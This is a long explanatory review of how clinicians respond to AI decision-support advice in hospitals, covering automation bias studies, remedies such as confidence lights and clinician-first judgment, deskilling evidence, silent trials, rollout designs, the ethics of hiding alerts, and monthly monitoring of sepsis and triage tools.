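The participants were also students with little prescribing experience. A newer experiment, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested physicians in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit. The physicians chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, then saw a safe or unsafe recommendation from an AI system. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials. Their first choices varied widely even with the same information, which makes a wrong recommendation harder to recognize than a prohibited drug. Newer experiments with pharmacists, such as *Effect of Artificial Intelligence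 Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, cover the simpler task of checking that the pills match the prescription.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The sample contained far more AI errors than a real clinic would see, but the result is a good reason not to show a reassuring "no interactions found" message when the software has checked only some of a patient's drugs.

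### Accuracy figures and confidence colors

Warning people that a tool makes mistakes is the easiest remedy. A warning didn't protect the students in the study by Lyell and colleagues, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of 2026 experiments with invented diseases, reports that warnings reduced the influence of a biased system.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and a confidence rating and colored light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval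 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers planned to base the light's color on the confidence of three language models. Each model would rate its confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 80% of the time, ratings of 60%, 70% and 80% would produce a red light.

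This is the most promising remedy, but planted errors are an easy test of it. The researchers had altered the recommendations, so other models had a good chance of detecting that something was wrong. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar material may make the same one, and the light could be green for the advice that most needs checking. A hospital should test the lights on real errors from the product it plans to buy.

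The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so either could account for the gain. If most of the gain comes from the lights, hospitals could instead withhold any recommendation that gets a red light.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Clinicians who decide before seeing the AI's advice can compare it with their own judgment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, summarizes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool. People who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more. Even physicians did this, particularly when the answer came with a written explanation.

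A randomized trial found no overall benefit from having clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's assessment before giving their own, and others gave theirs first and could then revise it. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the model's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

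The two findings are compatible. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in their trial, and the model working alone scored slightly higher than either group of physicians. When the advice is usually better than the clinician's own judgment, deferring to it raises the average score. The invented figures below show how two orders of presentation can produce similar accuracy but very different errors. In both, the tool is right in 90 of 100 decisions.

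| | Advice first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 99% | 95% |
| Wrong advice corrected | 20% | 50% |
| Errors from rejecting right advice | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Errors from accepting wrong advice | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Combined accuracy | 91.1% | 90.5% |

A hospital that fears following the tool into a mistake would choose the second column, even though its combined accuracy is slightly lower.

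Physicians in the trial who answered before seeing the AI's advice scored 75% on their first answers. After they saw the advice, their actionable decisions improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. No group answered a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the case.

Asking the clinician first can also influence the software. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and the model's answers then tended to match theirs. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the model's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model was not given them. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction to make an independent assessment, which the model did not always follow. For an independent second opinion, the software should produce its answer without access to the clinician's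 and display it after the clinician has answered.

This remedy suits triage best. The nurse could choose a level for the 74-year-old before seeing the suggestion, which would take a few seconds, and the software would display a message only if the two differed. In drug ordering, the doctor has already chosen by the time the checker runs. In sepsis care, the clinician may not consider sepsis until the alert appears, so withholding it until they have made a judgment would defeat its purpose.

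### Explanations and the effort of checking

Explanations can make bad advice more convincing, although they are meant to help clinicians spot it. In the study that Columbia DBMI summarizes, explanations raised the accuracy of members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

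Results in other studies of health professionals are not much better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomized study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and explanations did not fully restore it.

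One problem is that many explanations are approximations, produced by a separate calculation after the prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that these explanations can change when an input changes slightly, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. TriageGO uses the Shapley method, which produces this kind of explanation.

Facts that a clinician can check are more useful than an explanation of the software's reasoning. A doctor can confirm "Last INR 3.4, three weeks ago" in the record in a few seconds, whereas a paragraph on why the software rated the patient high-risk takes longer to read and gives the doctor little to confirm.

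The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. The participants were not treating patients, but the same is probably true at a busy triage desk, so changing a suggested triage level should take no more clicks than accepting it.

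### What training has achieved

Every participant in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the training course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial therefore doesn't show that training doesn't work, although it is sometimes cited as proof of that.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a better result but has the same gap. In Pakistan, 58 physicians trained to use language models completed a trial that gave half of them access to one. Those with access scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. The researchers take this as evidence of a critical need for AI education, but the trial did not test the effect of training because both groups had been trained. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

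Training may not teach people to notice when a tool has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's limits, then had them work through a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot's influence higher than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they knew it had changed their minds but apparently could not tell whether it had helped or misled them. Asking staff whether they feel over-reliant on a tool is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

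Lyell and colleagues list earlier attempts from aviation and other fields that also had little success, including training about automation bias, prompts to verify, and practice with a system that fails. Clinical experience seems to protect people more than any short course has, though even very experienced radiologists followed wrong mammogram ratings. Staff can't be expected to guess what a tool does not check or which kinds of patients it was never tested on, so a hospital should still teach them this.

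### When rejecting good advice costs more

Everything so far treats agreement with the tool as the danger. Clinicians also make mistakes that a tool could correct, if they let it.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. Only 12% initially chose the right triage decision, aspirin and immediate referral to the emergency department. Most wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. The physicians could change their answers after reading or asking for GPT-4's advice. Average accuracy over four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

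The physicians were willing to change their minds, and in this case they were right to. But the study tested only one case, and no group reconsidered its answers without the AI. The AI's advice was also good at the time. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which most of the physicians had mistakenly chosen on their own. In those instances, the same willingness to take advice would have confirmed the physicians' mistake.

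*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning on written cases. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish whether the physicians rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 image assessments in which clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the software's. They accepted the software's answer in 395 of these, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 16. They rejected it in the other 104 and were wrong in 71. The software may also have been wrong in some of those 71, but rejecting its answers clearly led to more errors than accepting them. Across the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing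 the software's output and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's first answer had matched the software's, so following its recommendation can't explain the change.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2026 cluster-randomized trial, in real clinics, of a language model that raised a red alert when it classified a clinician's documented plan as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use between its two arms, which may be partly because clinicians ignored advice.

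Clinicians also let bad advice through. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of them fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48, or 42%. If all errors were equally serious, the formula implies that this review would do more harm than good once clinicians rejected more than about 3.5% of the sound advice.

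Missed cases and false alarms are not equally serious, and with sepsis alerts the difference can change whether clinician review helps overall. Of every 100 TREWS alerts, about 25 were correct. Clinicians wrongly dismissed about 7 of those and rightly dismissed about 56 of the other 75. Their review raised accuracy from 25% to 74%, but they avoided only about eight false alarms for each septic patient whose alert they dismissed. By these numbers, a hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm would do slightly better to act on every alert. In practice, some patients whose alerts were dismissed got treatment anyway, and acting on every alert would soon exhaust the staff.

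Safeguards should depend on whether the advice raises or lowers the urgency of a patient's care. If a triage tool suggests a more urgent level than the nurse chose, accepting the suggestion should be easy, because a mistake mostly means that other patients wait somewhat longer. If it suggests a less urgent level, the nurse should first have to confirm a specific fact, such as a normal blood pressure. If a hospital demands the same scrutiny of every suggestion, its nurses will devote much of their attention to errors that hardly matter.

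### Whether unaided skill declines

Clinicians who rely on a tool every day may get worse at working without it. They would then be less able to recognize wrong advice before approving it, and less prepared when the software is down.

The evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and after their centers introduced such software. According to the final figures, given in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

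The study had no control group, so the software may not have caused the fall of six percentage points in three months. The fall is alarming if it did, but the patients may have changed. For instance, doctors may have reserved the software for the people most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the procedures without it.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

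| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate, so the doctors showed no loss or gain of skill. The inexperienced group's apparent gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each procedure, probably because the three who had found polyps most often at the start performed most of the group's colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the other four performed only 14 to 25 each in that phase, too few to say much about them individually.

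Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary, more like a lapse in attention than a lost skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have depended on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps.

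Neither study provides much evidence about triage or prescribing, where clinicians weigh facts about a patient instead of scanning a moving image. A hospital can still guard against the risk cheaply in triage by having nurses choose an urgency level before they see the AI's suggestion. The nurses keep practicing, and the hospital can compare their first choices from one year to the next.

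## Testing before launch and monitoring in use

Most of the evidence on these tools comes from other hospitals, with different patients and staff and often an older version of the software. A hospital that buys a tool therefore has to find out how it performs on its own wards. The safest way is to start with a test that can't affect patients, then let the tool influence care only as far as the results justify.

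| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Missing or late data, local accuracy, the number of alerts to expect | Accuracy below the agreed limit, or more alerts than staff can answer |
| Small supervised launch | Whether alerts reach the right person, and what that person does | A serious injury linked to the tool, or staff following much of its wrong advice |
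| Controlled comparison | Whether care and outcomes improve | More harm with the tool, or no improvement in care |
| Routine monitoring | Decline after an update, or a change in patients or staff habits | A serious injury, or figures beyond the agreed limits for several months |

The hospital should write down its limits for acceptable performance before it sees any results. By the time the results arrive, it will have paid for the software and trained its staff, and somebody will argue that a disappointing figure is good enough.

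A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, recommends much the same order, with a randomized trial before routine use. Few vendors can cite such a trial. A study reported by HealthDay (2026) found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025.

### Silent running

In silent running, the tool works on live data, but the clinicians treating the patients do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Toronto children's hospital used silent running to find that a model was useless before clinicians relied on it. The model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which infants would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent running, no better than chance.

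The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. Anyone who checked only the share of cases it caught would have thought it was perfect.

The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the developers had trained the model on JPEG files, and the new images were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUC to 0.84 without any retraining. The team then retrained the model with the new cases added, and it reached 0.92 in a second silent trial.

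A sepsis alert could fail in the same way if one hospital records temperature in Fahrenheit and another in Celsius, or if blood pressures reach the software an hour late. Silent running can also expose a flaw in how the developers chose their test patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside a medical record, gives the example of excluding patients using information that wasn't available when the model made its prediction. For instance, if a vendor tested its tool only on patients who stayed at least two days, the software can't apply that rule on the day of admission.

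The silent period has to be long enough to include a fair number of true cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions a month, 40 of them with sepsis, and the tool flags 26 of the 40. Its sensitivity is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 80%. After four similar months, the interval narrows to between 58% and 72%. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment covering 1,052 admissions, with results for each month.

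Someone also has to establish which patients had the condition. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures like AUC and PPV, but far fewer checked the output against the patients' actual clinical condition. At a minimum, clinicians who can't see the scores should review the charts of flagged patients and a random sample of the rest.

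No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, though the international CANAIRI project is developing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. In the United States, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says these studies typically qualify for faster ethics review, but the ethics board must still decide whether the software is a medical device.

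### A small launch and the DECIDE-AI guideline

Silent running can't show how clinicians will respond, so the next step is to switch the tool on for one or two wards. A named clinician should review every alert and the response to it each day, and be able to turn the tool off. Staff should know whom to call when the tool does something odd.

A pilot should last until the initial enthusiasm has faded. Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% in four weeks, so a one-week pilot would have greatly overstated how much people would keep using it.

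DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early live studies of AI decision support. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* says that Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts, and that it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would suit any study. One item covers the intended users, the tool's place in the care pathway and its intended effect on patients. Others cover errors, changes to the software during the study, and how far users agreed with its advice.

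Two related guidelines cover later work. SPIRIT-AI is for the protocol of a full trial and CONSORT-AI is for its results, as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains.

The checklist is also useful for judging published studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found only six eligible studies among 5,987 search results and counted how many of the AI items each one addressed. A buyer can check a vendor's study the same way, ask the vendor for any missing information, and use the checklist to outline its own pilot report. But a complete report doesn't make a pilot good evidence of benefit, because pilots usually have no control group.

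### Choosing a fair comparison

To find out whether the tool helps patients, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened without it. Each method of estimating this has a different bias.

| Design | Who is compared | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Patients on the same wards at different times | Anything else that changed, such as the season, the patients or the staff |
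| Stepped rollout, with wards in random order | Wards with and without the tool in the same month | Changes that affect some wards more than others, and patients who move between wards |
| Alerts shown for some patients and hidden for others, at random | Patients on the same wards at the same time | Staff who see alerts for one group may treat the other group differently |

Before-and-after studies are the easiest kind to run but give the least trustworthy results. After a Mount Sinai hospital in New York introduced its delirium model, the monthly share of patients with detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%, according to Yesil. Yesil warns that the earlier patients were older, with a median age of 78 against 76, but because delirium is more common in older people, that difference would make the rise look smaller. A bigger problem is that staff who look harder for delirium find more of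 it, even if patients recover no sooner.

A stepped rollout is stronger because some wards have the tool while others are still waiting for it. It still depends heavily on statistical adjustment for changes over time. According to Critical Care Reviews, raw mortality in the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts was almost the same with screening (3.2%) as without it (3.1%). The 15% reduction in mortality appeared only after adjustment. The adjusted result may be right, because 11.8% of patients in the screening group arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, but readers have to trust the adjustment. Results from a single hospital with six wards would be even harder to interpret, since one unusual ward could change the result.

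Randomizing individual patients avoids most of these problems. The software computes alerts for every patient and hides them for a random half. It should assign each patient once, for the whole stay, because a patient whose 2 p.m. alert is hidden could otherwise trigger a visible one at 3 p.m.

The comparison is still imperfect. Doctors who keep seeing alerts about one pattern may start to notice it unaided, which helps patients whose alerts are hidden and makes the tool look less useful. They may instead take the lack of an alert as reassurance, in which case those patients are harmed and the trial overstates the tool's benefit. Staff also receive only half the usual number of alerts, so the trial provides little evidence about alert fatigue after a full launch.

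For tools that issue an alert above a fixed score, *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients just above and just below the threshold, as the 2024 study of the Epic Deterioration Index did. This method doesn't require withholding any alerts, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

A single hospital will rarely have enough patients to measure an effect on deaths, whichever design it uses. A trial needs about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%. With 1,000 patients, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 5% or lower, which no alert is likely to achieve. A single hospital should therefore measure an outcome the alert affects more directly, such as time to treatment, and pool its data on deaths with other hospitals.

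### Whether it is ethical to hide an alert

The objection to hiding alerts is that if the software flags the 74-year-old as likely to deteriorate and nobody tells his nurse, the hospital is withholding information that might save him.

Hiding alerts from a trial's control group deprives those patients of a benefit only if the alerts help, which the trial is meant to find out. In the trial of kidney alerts, more patients died with the alert than without it at two of the six hospitals. The Philadelphia warfarin trial ended early because the order block delayed treatment, not because the control group went without a warning. Patients whose alerts stay hidden also get the same care as everyone got before the hospital bought the tool, provided that staff don't become less watchful when no alert appears.

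Hiding alerts is therefore defensible while their benefit is in real doubt, and harder to defend once good trials have settled the question. It is easiest to justify when staff can't respond to every alert anyway. If a team has time for only half of them, choosing that half at random is no less fair than answering whichever come first, and it helps the hospital learn whether the alerts help patients.

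An ethics board should approve the plan, staff should know that some alerts are hidden, and independent reviewers should check the results for harm partway through. The hospital can also show the most alarming scores for every patient. During silent running, a researcher who watches hidden alerts as they arrive and sees a patient in danger has to tell someone. It is simpler to review the alerts after the patients have gone home.

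### How a working alert spoils its own figures

Once the tool is live, its accuracy becomes harder to measure because treatment given after an alert can prevent the outcome the tool predicted. Suppose it flags ten of 100 patients as likely to need intensive care within two days. Without extra treatment, six of the ten would deteriorate, along with two patients it missed. Early treatment after the alert prevents four of the six cases, so only two of the ten flagged patients deteriorate.

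| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate (of 10) | 6 | 2 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate (of 90) | 2 | 2 |
| PPV | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |

The software is the same in both columns. The four patients whom treatment saved count as false alarms, so the tool looks less accurate when clinicians act on its alerts and treatment works, and it would look most accurate in a hospital where everybody ignored it.

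Retraining on these records makes the problem worse, because the new model learns that patients like these ten deteriorate only 20% of the time. If the alert fires at a predicted risk of 30%, the new version won't flag them. Staff will treat them later, and the four cases of deterioration that early treatment used to prevent may occur again.

The distortion can also raise PPV if the definition of sepsis relies on orders for cultures and antibiotics, because an alert that prompts those orders can cause a false alarm to be counted as a correct alert. A hospital therefore has to know how it defines a case before it can interpret a change in PPV.

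One proposed correction is to train a second model on records from before the launch and use it to estimate what would have happened without the alert, as *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* does. This works only if nothing else has changed since then. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate the results of different ones. A simple version uses the outcomes of flagged patients whom doctors did not treat to estimate how similar patients who were treated would have fared without treatment. But doctors tend not to treat patients who look well, often for reasons the record doesn't contain, so the untreated group may make the tool's warnings look less accurate than they were.

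Hiding a small random share of alerts gives a cleaner estimate of the positive predictive value (PPV). If a tool raises 74 alerts a month, hiding one in ten would give about 89 hidden alerts a year, enough to estimate the PPV to within about ten percentage points. Hiding alerts becomes harder to justify ethically once the hospital knows that the alert saves lives.

For routine use, the most practical correction is to judge each alert by the patient's condition when it fired. Reviewers read the chart only up to that time and decide whether the patient needed prompt assessment or treatment. The alerts for the four patients who recovered would then count as true. Reviewers will disagree about some cases, so two people should read at least a sample of the charts. For retraining, records from the silent period are safer than records from after launch, although ordinary care prevents some deterioration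 during the silent period too.

### A monthly review for one hospital

Monitoring matters because clinicians can't judge a model's performance across a population. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that this is because they see alerts one patient at a time. The poor accuracy of the first Epic Sepsis Model, for example, went unrecognized in routine use.

The plan below is for a sepsis alert. A missed case would be an undertriaged patient for a triage tool, or an injury from a drug pair that produced no warning for an interaction checker.

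| Figure | How to get it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per clinician per shift | Alert log and staff roster | The average, or the busiest tenth of shifts, passes the agreed limit |
| PPV | Chart review of 50 random alerts, reading only up to the alert | It stays below the limit for two or three months |
| Missed cases | Search of unflagged patients for sepsis diagnoses and unplanned intensive care | More misses, or slower treatment of them, than in silent running |
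| Time to response | Time from alert to first action, for the median and the slowest tenth | Responses come too late to change treatment |
| Overrides | Chart review of 30 random overrides | The share of wrong overrides rises |
| Accepted advice | Chart review of 20 random acceptances | The share of wrong acceptances rises |
| Results by patient group | The same figures by age, sex, ethnicity, language and ward | One group has clearly more misses or false alerts |

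At ten minutes a chart, the three sampled reviews take about 17 hours a month. If that is too much, a hospital could review fewer charts, but it shouldn't drop the sample of accepted advice, because nobody complains about that advice.

Acceptance rate is missing from the table on purpose. In this invented example, the tool raises 100 alerts each month, and 30 are right.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
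| Right alerts accepted (of 30) | 27 | 12 |
| Wrong alerts accepted (of 70) | 13 | 28 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |
| Share of right alerts dismissed | 10% | 60% |
| Share of wrong alerts accepted | 19% | 40% |

Staff accept 40% of alerts in both March and September. In March they are telling good alerts from bad ones, but by September their choices are no better than chance.

A lasting rise in the share of correct alerts that clinicians dismiss is a sign of alert fatigue, though overwork and distrust can also cause it. Reviewers can see the rise in the monthly review's sample of overrides, of which 5% were wrong in March and 30% in September. The share of wrong alerts that clinicians accept is a sign of automation bias, and reviewers can see it in the sample of accepted advice.

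Doctors would have made some of those mistakes without the alert, and silent running shows how often. If doctors gave antibiotics to 15% of patients with a wrong hidden alert, and now give them to 40% of patients with a wrong visible one, the difference of 25 percentage points is a fair estimate of the alert's influence. The same comparison can reveal errors of omission. If septic patients without a flag waited three hours for antibiotics during silent running and now wait five, staff may be taking the missing flag as reassurance.

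Small numbers can mislead a committee that meets monthly. With 100 reviewed alerts, a PPV of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and with 50 it is about 13. A fall to 24% in one month may therefore be due to chance. Results by patient group need a year of data or more. In the second silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, the model caught every blocked kidney in girls, but that result rests on only six ultrasound observations. Results by group are still worth tracking because a tool can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one group, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns.

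A single serious injury should prompt an immediate review. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends preparing a rollback plan in advance and validating the tool again after any material update. The new version can run silently beside the old one for a month or two before replacing it. The rollback plan should also specify who can switch the tool off at any hour and how staff will work without it.

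No trial has tested a monitoring plan like this one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### How many hospitals check their tools

US hospitals have reported more local testing in recent years, but it remains uneven. A study published in January 2025, based on 2023 survey answers, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to do so, the university adds. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were also more likely to test models that predict inpatient risk than those for billing or outpatient follow-up.

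The next year's survey, published in 2025, found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer had checked all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias), and these are probably the better figures to compare with the earlier 61% and 44%. About 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch.

The survey goes to the person who knows most about each hospital's information technology. Very few of these respondents said their hospital had done no testing at all, but 15% did not know whether anyone had checked the tools for accuracy, 21% did not know whether anyone had checked them for bias, and 18% did not know whether anyone monitored them.

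In its 2025 survey, the American Hospital Association asks whether models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system" (AHA, 2025). A yes may say little about how well a model works at the hospital answering, because a small hospital can say yes if its parent organization tested the model at a big teaching hospital 100 miles away. The association doesn't ask what the tests found or whether anyone changed a threshold as a result.

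Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed answers to the 2025 survey from 2,203 hospitals. They found that 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. Their paper doesn't cover testing, but the 2025 questionnaire also included questions about local tests of generative AI. Those answers will matter more as hospitals start to use language models for clinical advice.

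Hospitals usually share responsibility for evaluation among several groups. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI named a special committee or task force, 60% department leaders, 56% a decision support committee, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. About three-quarters named more than one of these, and 3% named none. Several groups can catch more problems than one, but each can assume that another is reading the monthly figures. Every tool should have one named owner, preferably a clinician, who signs the review and has the authority to switch the tool off.
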